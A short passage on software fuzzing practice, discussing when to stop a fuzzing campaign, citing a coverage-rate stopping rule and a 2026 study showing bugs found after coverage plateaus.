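Finally, the team has to decide when to stop fuzzing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. But coverage can level off before the bugs run out. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), coverage stayed almost flat between 6 and 72 hours while some fuzzers kept finding bugs. When coverage levels off, the team should try a new grammar rule or a stronger oracle before stopping.
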